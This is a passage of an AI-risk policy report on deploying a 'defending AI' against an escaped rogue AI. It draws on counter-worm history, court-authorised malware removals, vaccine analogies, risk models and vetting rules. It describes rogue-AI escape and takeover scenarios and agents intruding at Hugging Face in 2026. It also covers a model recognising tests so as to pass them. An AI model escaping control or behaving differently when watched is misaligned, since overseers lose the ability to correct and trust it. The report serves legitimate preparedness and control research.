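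Timers don't always stop a worm. A second version of Welchia appeared in late February 2004, set to run for another three months. *Strategies of Computer Worms* reports that many worms never stop because their timers contain bugs, and that people have altered other people's worms to run forever. A rogue AI that captured a copy of the defending AI might alter it in the same way.

### Four minutes to respond

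Weaver and Ellis used a simulation to test whether a better counter-worm could have won if someone had released it sooner. A malicious worm spread among 300,000 vulnerable computers, with each copy trying 200 random internet addresses per second. The researchers then released a counter-worm that spread at the same speed and protected any machine it reached first.

The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so each copy of the malicious worm would find a new victim about every 72 seconds at first:

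4.3 billion / (200 × 300,000) ≈ 72 seconds

At that rate, one infected computer becomes 30 in about four minutes. Thirty is only 0.01% of the vulnerable machines, but if both worms grow equally fast from then on, the malicious one keeps its lead of 30 to 1. The counter-worm can expect to reach about one machine in 31 before its rival does:

| Computers infected when the counter-worm starts | Share it could expect to protect |
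|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 30 (0.01%) | 3% |
| 300 (0.1%) | 0.3% |
| 3,000 (1%) | 0.03% |

This simple calculation agrees well with the simulation, which Weaver and Ellis ran 100 times. In the typical run, a counter-worm released at 0.01% infection saved just under 3% of the computers. Later releases made almost no difference.

The result depends on the two worms spreading equally fast. Defenders could do better with a list of vulnerable machines prepared in advance, but Weaver and Ellis reply that the attacker could prepare one too. The simulation also leaves out removing the malicious worm from machines it has already infected, which they consider unreliable because intruders often repair the flaw they came in through.

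Nobody can write and test a counter-worm in four minutes. Defenders could write one beforehand and let a detection system release it, but the best systems Weaver and Ellis knew of in 2006 gave a false alarm slightly more than once a day. Automatic release would therefore have put a counter-worm on the internet within about a day, probably in response to a false alarm.

Weaver and Ellis recommend patch-management systems instead of worms. The owner of each computer installs a small program that receives repairs from a central source. Such a system can be faster than a worm because the source doesn't have to search for machines, and it reaches only machines whose owners have agreed. Its behaviour is also more predictable, so engineers can test it more easily. But it can't reliably remove an intruder that has already taken over a machine and switched the program off. Weaver and Ellis accept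 this limit, but it matters a great deal when a rogue AI has already spread.

### Removing malware with a court's permission

American investigators have since deleted malicious software from other people's computers without releasing a worm. In early 2021, hackers broke into many organisations' Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind small programs that let them return. Most owners who knew about the break-in removed them, but hundreds of servers still had the programs weeks later. In April, a federal court allowed the FBI to send those servers a command that deleted the programs.

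The second case involved PlugX, malicious software that the US Justice Department linked to hackers working for the Chinese government. PlugX had a built-in command for deleting itself, and French investigators and a private security company had found a way to send that command to infected computers. The FBI tested the command, obtained warrants, and used it to remove PlugX from thousands of computers in the United States. The operation ended in January 2025.

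These operations differed from Welchia in several ways:

| | Reaper | Welchia | The FBI's removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave permission | The computers' operators | Nobody | A court |
| How it reached each machine | It moved through the network | It copied itself from machine to machine | Investigators sent a command |
| What it changed | Copies of Creeper | Blaster, a flaw in Windows, and its own hidden entrance | One known piece of malicious software |
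| How it ended | After a short demonstration | On a fixed date | When investigators stopped sending commands or the warrant expired |

The most important limit was probably that the FBI's commands couldn't spread from one machine to another. If a command had gone wrong, investigators could have stopped sending it, and only the machines they had already contacted would have been affected. Welchia spread by itself, so any mistake in it reached every machine it infected.

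The second limit in the Exchange case was that investigators deleted only what they had already identified. They left the flaw in the servers alone and didn't look for other malicious software. This made the operation safer, but hackers could still break in again through the same flaw. Welchia tried to do more on each computer and caused far more trouble.

A judge's approval mattered too, because investigators had to put the operation's limits in writing before it began. To get a warrant, they had to describe which machines they would enter, what they would do there, and for how long. Outsiders could later check whether the operation had kept to those limits. Investigators also had to try to tell the machines' owners afterwards.

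These removals are good models for deleting known copies of a program from known machines, but they wouldn't transfer easily to a fight against a rogue AI. The malicious programs didn't move, hide or change in response to the investigators, who could even remove PlugX by sending it a self-delete command. A rogue AI would be unlikely to keep such a command. American warrants also don't authorise searches of computers in other countries, and Weaver and Ellis warn that a country damaged by another government's counter-worm might treat it as an act of war.

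### The 1942 yellow fever vaccine

One medical countermeasure did great harm even though its makers were competent and meant well. After the United States entered the Second World War, the Army vaccinated its soldiers against yellow fever, fearing that they would catch it in the tropics or that an enemy might use it as a weapon. The makers added human blood serum to keep the vaccine stable, but some of the donors carried hepatitis B, and the vaccine passed it on to soldiers.

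Researchers who tested veterans' blood in the 1980s estimated that about 330,000 people had been infected. Most never became noticeably ill, but tens of thousands of soldiers developed jaundice. The Army switched to a vaccine made without serum in 1942, after the outbreak had begun.

By contrast, American troops had no outbreak of yellow fever during the war. The vaccine therefore did more visible harm than the disease. That doesn't prove vaccinating them was a mistake, since nobody knows how many would have caught yellow fever without the vaccine.

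The Army could not test each batch for hepatitis B because no test existed yet. The disease also takes months to cause symptoms, so a soldier could seem healthy for weeks after the injection. The only direct way to find the problem was to vaccinate a smaller group and wait. But doctors had already seen jaundice in people who received similar vaccines containing serum, and the Army could have heeded those warnings without knowing what caused the jaundice.

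A defending AI could be dangerous in a similar way. It might behave well in a short trial, then cause harm once it had more access or met a situation the trial hadn't included. Defenders might miss the fault because they had no test for it. If they deployed the AI on every network at once, they would have no networks without it for comparison and no other system to fall back on.

### Operation Warp Speed

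Medicines developed in an emergency don't have to repeat the harm they were meant to stop. Developing a vaccine normally takes years, but Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, began in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccines that December. The programme saved time mainly by overlapping steps that companies would normally take one after another. In particular, manufacturers began producing vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked.

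Suppose testing a vaccine takes eight months and setting up production takes four. If the company waits for the results before it starts production, people get the vaccine after 12 months. If it does both at once, they get it after eight. The testing is just as thorough, but the money spent on production is wasted if the vaccine fails. Warp Speed moved much of that financial risk from the companies to the government, which could afford to lose the money.

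The programme kept the large trials. Each of the main vaccines was tested against a placebo in tens of thousands of volunteers, and regulators waited for about two months of safety data from most participants before authorising emergency use. This follow-up was shorter than normal, so the programme accepted some extra uncertainty about long-term effects.

Large trials can still miss rare harms. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine and a side effect affects one in 5,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 95%. If it affects one in 500,000, the chance is only about 3%. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine turned out to cause a rare and dangerous clotting disorder that its trial had been too small to find. Monitoring after release revealed the disorder once millions of people had received the vaccine, and American regulators paused its use in April 2021 while they investigated.

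As with a vaccine, defenders could save time by preparing to deploy an AI while engineers are still testing it. They could negotiate access to networks and prepare computing power, then abandon those preparations if the AI fails. But good test results may be less reassuring than they are for a vaccine that harms one patient in 500,000, because a rogue AI might seek out the defending AI's rare failures in a way that a virus can't.

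### Which checks do people drop first?

People in a hurry are likely to skip the checks that take the most time and have the least obvious benefit. They will usually check that a countermeasure works, because failure would be immediate and embarrassing. Welchia did delete Blaster and install the patch. They are less likely to look for side effects on others, delayed effects, and ways to reverse the measure. These were the problems with Welchia's pings and with the serum in the vaccine.

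Whether people drop a check also depends on how visible the victims of delay are. When a regulator approves a harmful drug in normal times, the people it harms are easy to identify, but those who died waiting for a good drug are not, which gives regulators a reason to be cautious. An emergency can reverse this. If a rogue AI is shutting down hospitals and a tested weapon against it isn't ready, everyone can see the harm from waiting, while a second failure is still hypothetical. Captain Christopher's regret about two days shows how quickly careful testing can look like a mistake.

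The people who decide to release a countermeasure may also not be the ones it harms. When Welchia caused queues at Vancouver airport, the passengers had to wait, not the worm's author. If a government releases a defending AI to protect its own networks and the AI damages computers abroad, much of the harm falls on people who had no say. By contrast, Warp Speed worked partly because the government that wanted speed paid for the wasted production.

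Temporary measures can outlast the emergency. The national emergency that President Carter declared in November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, was still in force more than 40 years later, although the hostages came home in January 1981. Whoever ends an emergency power has to say that the danger is over and will be blamed if it returns, whereas keeping the power rarely gets anyone into trouble. Officials also find new uses for the power, and organisations come to depend on it.

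A defending AI would be especially hard to retire because nobody could be sure that it had deleted the last copy of the rogue AI. There would always be an argument for running the defending AI another month. Tomlinson faced the same problem with Reaper. An end date fixed in advance would help, because the AI would then be shut down unless someone justified keeping it. But the officials who set the date could extend it, and might well do so after a frightening few weeks.

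### Did AI companies hurry in 2026?

AI developers' recent behaviour seems to contradict the claim that emergencies produce haste. After the incidents of summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, and OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, even though delay is expensive in such a competitive industry.

This is evidence that companies can choose caution after a scare, but caution was unusually easy here. The dangerous agents were the companies' own and ran on computers the companies could switch off, so pausing was itself the countermeasure and reduced the danger immediately. The companies themselves bore most of the losses, in time and revenue. They would also have faced much more criticism for pressing on than for stopping.

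All of this would be different against an active rogue AI that had escaped its developer's computers. The rogue AI would keep operating while the defending AI was paused. Every day of extra testing would give it another day to spread, and its victims would be demanding action. The company with the most capable defending AI might be criticized for holding it back, as the Navy's managers could have been for holding back a patch.

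There was a small example of this the same summer. OpenAI could investigate its models after stopping them, but Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion at once and took the shortcut of using GLM-5.2 without having vetted it for the job.

The pauses also came after the harm. In June, OpenAI's staff had let the test continue despite an alarm. Caution would have caused little disruption then and might have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, but nobody yet felt there was an emergency. People may therefore be too relaxed before a crisis and then respond too hastily once it starts.

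## When is deploying the defending AI worth the risk?

Deploying a defending AI is worth the risk if it lowers the total chance of catastrophe, counting the harm that either AI might do. A system that only reads logs usually meets this standard, but whether one that pursues the rogue AI across other people's networks does depends on numbers that nobody would know in a crisis. Defenders can often improve their odds by testing the system first and giving it permissions gradually, unless the rogue AI is spreading too fast to allow this.

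### A simple model

The decision depends on three probabilities:

- *q* is the chance of catastrophe if people hold the defending AI back and rely on other measures, such as cutting off power and networks.
- *r* is the chance that the rogue AI wins, and causes a catastrophe, even though people deploy the defending AI.
- *m* is the chance that the defending AI beats the rogue AI but then causes a catastrophe of its own. It counts only the cases in which the rogue AI has lost.

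If people deploy the defending AI, the total risk is therefore:

*r* + (1 − *r*)*m*

Deployment lowers the risk when this is less than *q*, which means that:

*m* < (*q* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the rogue AI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe if people hold the defending AI back, and a 10% chance if they deploy it. Deployment is then worth the risk as long as *m*, the chance that the defending AI causes its own catastrophe, is below 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33%. If *m* were 25%, for example, deploying the defending AI would reduce the total risk from 40% to 32.5%.

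If the rogue AI is less dangerous, with *q* at 10% and *r* at 5%, then *m* must be below 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. The defending AI still halves the risk from the rogue one, but there is much less risk to remove. If *r* is as high as *q*, deployment can't help, however small *m* is. That could happen if the rogue AI is likely to take over the defending one.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares launching an AI far more intelligent than humans to risky heart surgery, which may kill the patient but may also cure a fatal illness. In the paper's simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average without such an AI and 1,400 with it, so launching it would raise their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97%. The surgery analogy fits a defending AI well, but the 97% threshold doesn't apply. It is that high because the possible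 gain in life expectancy is so large, whereas a defending AI would at best return things to how they were before the rogue AI.

### Testing first

Suppose *q* is 40% and the defending AI comes from the same training method as the rogue one. In an earlier invented example, such a system had a 37% chance of being misaligned. If every misaligned system would cause a catastrophe, *m* is also 37%. Testing gives the rogue AI more time, but it may let engineers find and fix faults:

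| Choice | *r* | *m* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | – | – | 40% |
| Deploy now | 10% | 37% | 43% |
| Test and repair, then deploy | 20% | 10% | 28% |

Testing is the best choice here even though it doubles the chance that the rogue AI wins. It would still be better than holding back as long as the delay didn't raise *r* above about 33%.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of deploying a superintelligent AI against the protection it would offer, including protection from malicious AI systems. According to the model, people should keep waiting as long as the daily percentage increase in the chance of a safe deployment is greater than the daily risk of catastrophe from waiting.

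For example, suppose each day of testing removes a tenth of the remaining danger from the defending AI, starting at 37%. Suppose also that the defending AI always wins once people deploy it, so the rogue AI can cause a catastrophe only while they wait. The total risk is then:

| Days of testing | Rogue AI has a 1% daily chance of causing a catastrophe | Rogue AI has a 5% daily chance |
|---|---|---|
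| 0 | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 34% | 37% |
| 7 | 23% | 43% |
| 14 | 20% | 55% |
| 28 | 26% | 77% |

Two weeks of testing is about right against the slower rogue AI. A day of testing makes almost no difference against the faster one, and a week makes things worse.

Binder also shows that if the danger of waiting never falls below some minimum, people should eventually deploy the system however risky it is, because the danger would otherwise add up until disaster was nearly certain. This argument doesn't always apply to a rogue AI. If people can contain it by switching off the machines it runs on, they may be right never to deploy the defending AI.

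These examples assume that testing makes the defending AI safer quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a study of how fast to develop advanced AI, points out that extra time helps only if safety researchers use it to reduce the danger, and that nobody has measured how effectively they do so. In the study's main scenario, halving the danger takes 2.9 months even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety research. At that rate, cutting *m* from 37% to 10% would take about six months.

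Bostrom expects faster progress once researchers have the real system to study, perhaps for weeks or months before the easy improvements run out. A defending AI that already exists would be at that stage. This pattern is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and defenders facing a rogue AI might not have even a few weeks.

### Finding out whether the AI is safe

Tests can also help by showing whether to use the AI, even if they don't make it any safer. Suppose again there is a 37% chance that the defending AI is misaligned and would cause a catastrophe. A test catches 80% of misaligned systems, wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and takes long enough to raise *r* to 20%.

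The AI passes the test about 64% of the time. If it passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 12%, and deploying it carries a total risk of 29%. If it fails, people hold it back and face the original 40% risk. The average risk is about 33%, which is lower than the risk of deploying at once or holding back without a test.

But if officials are so desperate that they will deploy the AI whatever the result, they still lose the time spent testing, and the risk rises to about 50%, higher than if they had skipped the test. Bostrom likewise says the value of safety testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. He recommends choosing a policy that responds to evidence instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

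He also makes only modest claims about what tests can reveal. In his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody changed the systems between tests, one with an 80% risk would pass five in a row only about 0.03% of the time, compared with 33% for one with a 20% risk and 59% for one with a 10% risk. Tests like these could keep out a terrible system, which may be enough when *m* has to be below 33%, but they couldn't show that *m* was below 5%.

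### Choices that people can't undo

Economists have studied similar decisions since the 1970s. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a wilderness when its value is uncertain. Development is hard to undo, so waiting has extra value if people expect to learn more before they decide. This extra value is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

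Releasing a defending AI that copies itself across the internet would be an irreversible commitment, since nobody could be sure of getting every copy back. But the rogue AI's spread may be irreversible too. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) examines the same conflict in pollution policy. People can't recover the money they spend on reducing pollution, but they may not be able to repair the damage if they wait.

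In his example, a policy costs $2 billion and has an expected benefit of $2.5 billion, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Yet waiting ten years is better by $87 million, because the pollution may turn out to be less harmful than feared, and then no one has to spend the $2 billion. If the pollution clears half as fast, though, acting now is better by $162 million.

So uncertainty isn't always a reason to wait. If the rogue AI is running in a few data centres that people could disconnect next week, they lose little by testing the defending AI until then. If it is taking over thousands of machines a day, waiting a week may allow irreversible damage.

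### Adding permissions one at a time

People can usually choose something between giving the defending AI full freedom and not using it at all. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, finds that irreversibility generally favours smaller commitments than a short-sighted calculation would. Exceptions include cases where the benefits of acting rise over time, as they might when a rogue AI is spreading.

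Suppose that *q* is 40% and people can give the defending AI one of three levels of freedom, each including the jobs before it:

| What the defending AI may do | *r* | *m* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and advise people | 30% | 1% | 31% |
| Isolate machines with human approval | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| Pursue the rogue AI on its own | 10% | 37% | 43% |

Pursuit gives the best chance of beating the rogue AI but carries the highest total risk. Starting with the safer jobs makes pursuit harder to justify. When the alternative was holding the defending AI back completely, pursuit was acceptable if *m* was below 33%. Now the alternative is isolating machines, which has a total risk of 24%, so *m* must be below (0.24 − 0.1) / 0.9, or about 16%.

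The limit on *m* could change again if the rogue AI begins moving faster than people can approve each isolation. In that case, *r* for isolating machines might rise from 20% to 30%, the same as for reading logs alone. Reading logs would then be the safest alternative, with a total risk of 31%, and pursuit would be acceptable for *m* up to about 23%. Defenders should therefore repeat the comparison as the situation changes.

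Gradual deployment also produces evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models how to regulate risky technology, and distinguishes learning by doing (using more of the technology and seeing what happens) from learning by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case guarantee. This limit caps how far the technology can expand in each period, and the regulator adjusts it as evidence arrives. The result holds even if the company knows more than the regulator or cares less about the harm.

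Defenders could expand a defending AI's permissions in stages. It might read logs on the first day, isolate a few test machines on the second, and work on a hospital network only after people had checked what it did. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that people lose some of the technology's benefits by going slowly, but not that an enemy grows stronger in the meantime. Their result therefore supports a series of limits but doesn't show how quickly defenders should raise them.

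They also allow for side effects that appear only when people use a technology widely for a long time. A trial could miss these effects if it is brief or if its permissions are narrow.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, draws on earlier research to say that a trial gives people a real option only if the possible loss is limited and a meaningful decision follows. A trial in which the AI reads logs on an isolated computer could meet both conditions. The possible loss is not limited if the AI can copy itself onto other machines, and no meaningful decision follows if officials have already decided to ignore the outcome.

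### Unequal catastrophes and linked risks

In the model, the two catastrophes are equally bad, but in reality they might not be. A catastrophe caused by the defending AI could plausibly be twice as bad as one caused by the rogue AI, because people might have given the defending AI data centres and access to essential systems that the rogue AI never had. The limit on *m* in the first example would then fall from 33% to about 17%. If the defending AI's catastrophe would be half as bad, the limit would rise to 67%.

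The three probabilities can also change together. A defending AI that shares the rogue AI's flaw might be more likely to cause harm after winning and also less likely to win, perhaps because it protects the rogue AI. In the first example, if *r* rose from 10% to 25%, the limit on *m* would fall from 33% to 20%. Defenders would then need a safer system, even though the shared flaw might make theirs more dangerous.

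The people deciding also may not face the same risks as everyone else. Suppose *q* is 40% and *r* is 10% for a government under heavy attack, but *q* is 10% and *r* is 5% for the world as a whole. The government would accept an *m* of up to 33%, but the world should accept at most 5%.

Binder warns that better safety techniques can make this worse. The government would not deploy the AI with *m* at 40%, but it would if a new technique cut *m* to 20%. Deploying the AI would then lower the government's own risk from 40% to 28% but raise the world's from 10% to 24%.

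Competition can also make people act too soon. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build very capable AI. In the model, when a catastrophe would hurt all the competitors equally, how bad it would be doesn't affect when they deploy, because each compares going first with going second and would be hurt just as badly either way. Governments might race in the same way if the first to deploy a defending AI gained control of the machines it cleared. They would have less reason to hurry if going first brought no advantage.

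### Are the numbers worth anything?

Nobody would know *m* in a crisis, and they might not know *q* or *r* either. In RAND's rogue-AI exercises, Smith and colleagues found that players badly needed to know who or what was behind the attack, and could hardly judge how it would end without knowing this. Vermeer's doubts about a hunter/killer AI apply to both *r* and *m*.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to using such estimates at all, describing the problem as speculation that "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that past data are little help, because the number of deaths AI has caused so far would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction but reflects today's systems, not the future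 ones that people worry about.

In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that probabilities complement other tools, such as scenario planning, and let people check whose predictions turn out to be accurate. Being able to check predictions is a good reason to record estimates, but it helps less with a decision that people may make only once. Bostrom advises readers of his paper not to fixate on its specific numbers.

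The objection is serious for this model. With *q* at 40% and *r* at 10%, deployment looks wrong if *m* is 37% and right if *m* is 30%. No test available in an emergency could distinguish between those two figures, so an official who wanted to deploy the AI could choose the lower one.

Some decisions don't need a precise estimate of *m*. Letting the defending AI read logs is worth the risk if it lowers the rogue AI's chance of winning from 40% to 30% and *m* is below about 14%. *m* seems unlikely to be higher than that for a system that can't change anything, provided that people check its advice. For pursuit, reasonable people might put *m* anywhere from 5% to 60%, which gives a total risk between about 15% and 64%. With a range that wide, defenders would do better to ask whether they could still switch the AI off than to argue about whether *m* is 30% or 37%.

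## What can be tested, authorised and kept ready before a crisis?

For the safer jobs, defenders can prepare most of what a defending AI needs: a tested model, computers to run it on, people who have practised with it, and written rules for starting and stopping it. They can prepare much less for an AI that would pursue a rogue AI across other people's networks. Tests can't show that such a system is safe, and nobody has the authority to release it in every country it might enter. By October 2026, AI companies were giving selected defenders access to their strongest models, but mainly for repairing software in advance.

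### What officials found they lacked

In spring 2025, RAND ran an exercise called "Robot Insurgency" four times, to find out what the American government would want during an AI crisis. Each run lasted two hours, and the players didn't have to prepare. They played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. Smith and colleagues describe a story in two parts:

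1. A huge cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people die. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.
2. A week later, the government confirms that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread around the world and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they want.

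The groups had between 11 and 14 players. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and researchers from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. One group consisted entirely of current or former officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

The players' main difficulty was deciding who had attacked them. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. A government can't easily mobilise against a country and ask for its help in the same week, so acting on a wrong guess could rule out the right response.

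In the exercise, players learned after a week who had developed the rogue AI. In July 2026, Hugging Face also waited about a week to learn whose agents had broken in, and it found out only because OpenAI got in touch. Attribution could take much longer if the developer of a rogue AI doesn't recognise its own system or keeps quiet.

The players therefore looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. An AI that reads logs would belong on the same list, because investigators need to know what an intruder did, whether it was a person or a machine.

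All four groups also wanted to attack the rogue AI, but they didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI attacks would probably require AI, and asked for plans to develop and deploy it quickly. They also wanted to be able to capture and study copies of the attacking AI, and to have rules of engagement for an opponent that isn't a state. They noted that most of the people with the right skills work for private companies.

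These requests show what officials would want to use, but not whether it would work, because the players never received the tools they asked for. RAND may give them to later groups. Smith and colleagues report that many players also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI had spread as far as it had in the scenario. Developing a defending AI quickly in the middle of a crisis also comes close to the dilemma at the start of this report, since the defender could become a second rogue AI. The players' own conclusion, that the work has to be done before a crisis, is more useful.

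### What a prepared capacity would contain

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends limiting the parts of an AI system's deployment that people can see from outside, because researchers don't yet know which abilities or tendencies would make a system escape control. These are the system's setting and task, the means it has to affect the world, and its permission to use them. For example, an AI might be able to open a social media site but lack permission to post there. The playbook advises asking whether the task needs each of these means, listing everything each would make possible, and then allowing the minimum.

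Suppose a group of hospitals wants an AI ready to investigate intrusions. The group would choose a model, test a fixed version on log analysis, and perhaps keep another developer's model to check important findings. Both models would run on computers with no connection to the hospitals' network, and staff would bring them copies of the logs. An intruder in the network couldn't reach the models directly, and the models couldn't change anything on the network. The models would also keep working if the government restricted the internet.

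The same isolation would help with research. Generous and colleagues want an air-gapped machine, one with no network connection, for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions. Engineers could use it to set a defending AI against a captured rogue one. The researchers also call for dedicated teams and resources to be in place before a crisis, with legislation to support them.

The hospitals would need trained operators at all hours, because the July intrusion took place over a weekend. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one operator on duty around the clock would take at least five people working 40-hour weeks. A single hospital might find that too expensive, but a regional team could serve many.

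The operators would also need practice. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), recommends that AI developers write clear procedures for raising the alarm and hold regular exercises. A good drill for the hospitals might start at three on a Sunday morning, with a planted intruder and no working phones. Players in one of the RAND exercises pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications. In some drills, the defending AI should confidently recommend isolating the wrong machine, to test whether anyone objects. Staff should also practise switching the defending AI off.

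### How vetting could proceed

Testers could vet the hospitals' model in steps, from the cheapest test to the most realistic:

1. Write down the job, the permissions and the mistakes that would disqualify the model.
2. Give it records of past intrusions that investigators now understand, with the details altered in case the model has read about them in training.
3. Add faked entries and text written to mislead or recruit it.
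4. Leave it a tempting way to exceed its limits, such as a working password that it has no permission to use.
5. Have another AI system attack the network while it investigates, and adapt to what it does.
6. Run it alongside the hospitals' normal security team for some months, with permission only to read.

If testers hide 50 hostile actions in the logs and the model finds 48, its success rate for actions of that kind is probably between 86% and 99.5%. But the testers have to invent the actions, and a rogue AI may do things they didn't think of.

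Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use, and AISI found in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra sometimes noticed it was in a simulation. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can pass all six steps, and more testing won't remove this limit.

Even an aligned model can fail, which Apollo's playbook calls "pure malfunction". In its example, from OpenAI's early models GPT-2 and GPT-3, a user asked about one very rare string of letters and the model explained the word "distribute" instead. Nobody would have thought of testing that string. A rogue AI with its own copy of the defending model could search for other strings that cause such failures.

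Apollo concludes that nobody can prove beforehand that a powerful AI will never malfunction. The question arises again whenever its abilities, permissions or surroundings change, so "every deployment is a roll of the dice". If each of 50 such changes had an independent 1% chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one serious failure would be about 39%.

The argument is sound, but it also applies to airliners, which people still use. Whether a system is safe enough to use depends on how often it fails and whether people can recover from the failure. If the hospitals' model overlooks a stolen password, staff may still change that password as a precaution, but if an AI that copies itself between networks malfunctions, there may be no way to recall it. Vetting can therefore justify using AI for jobs where mistakes are recoverable, but it does much less to justify using it to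 pursue a rogue AI, where a single mistake might be irreversible.

### Rules for switching it on

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, whoever is on duty has to decide under pressure. OpenAI's staff made such a decision in June 2026, when they let the ExploitGym test continue.

Rules for when to respond could start from warning levels. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a scale in which isolated incidents count as level 2 and consistent patterns across different uses as level 3. The signs of level 4 include strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and few ways of containing the AI remain, so a rule that triggered a response only then would be nearly useless. Even a rule set at level 3 could be too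 slow for an AI that copies itself, because a single isolated incident might be its escape.

Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents and escalation against an AI that is resisting. Circuit breakers act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. In escalation, people choose each step deliberately, get approval from a higher level for each harsher step, and keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

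Whether a defending AI can start automatically or needs deliberate approval depends on its job. Reading logs can start automatically because it causes little disruption and people can stop it at any time, but pursuing a rogue AI needs deliberate approval. Gruetzemacher places defending AI in two different classes. He lists "countermeasure AI" among the mildest measures, those that disrupt at most a single data centre, but a footnote puts the AI tools that Vermeer describes in the next class up, with network shutdowns. Both could be right, because an AI that works inside one building is very different from one that moves between networks. But a rule worded only as "deploy countermeasure AI" might let a junior official release a hunter/killer.

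The rules should therefore name the job. A simple set might look like this:

| Job | What starts it | Who approves | When permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Any serious alarm | Nobody (automatic) | After a week |
| Isolating machines | Two independent signs of an intruder | The organisation's duty officer | After 24 hours |
| Removing known copies | Confirmed copies on named machines | The machines' owners or a court | After each batch of machines |
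| Pursuit across networks | Confirmed spread that safer measures can't stop | The governments concerned | After a few hours, unless they renew it |

Any response that starts automatically has to be harmless, because false alarms are common. If 1,000 organisations each had one false alarm every three years, there would be nearly one a day in total. An AI that read some logs unnecessarily would do little harm, but if these alarms automatically released a hunter/killer, a false alarm would probably release one within the first week.

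Requiring too many conditions can also cause officials to miss real emergencies. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes eight criteria, considered one after another, and stresses that escalation must come early enough for countries to benefit from working together. If an emergency had to meet all eight, and officials judged each one correctly 95% of the time, independently, they would recognise only about 66% of real emergencies (0.95^8).

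### What exists now

The most developed programmes give defenders access to models before an attack. In April 2026, Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally, to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also reports that the model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

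By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. Finding flaws faster would therefore do little on its own to make networks harder for a rogue AI to enter, because a flaw stays open until someone patches it.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations could join the project if they met Anthropic's requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) says they included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of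 free credits that Anthropic later set up for organisations that help volunteers secure open-source software.

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single tier of special access with three. Its *Cyber Verification Program* lets security teams on any paid plan apply for the tier that suits their work, and Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. The tiers cover Claude Mythos 5.1, the strongest of the models.

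OpenAI has a Trusted Access programme. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it would widen access and loosen the model's cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

These programmes give defenders permission to use a model, but they don't supply isolated computers, operators or drills. The models run on the developers' machines or those of large cloud companies, so a defender could lose access if the internet failed or the developer had to shut its models down. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. This is awkward, especially if the rogue AI comes from the company making the decision.

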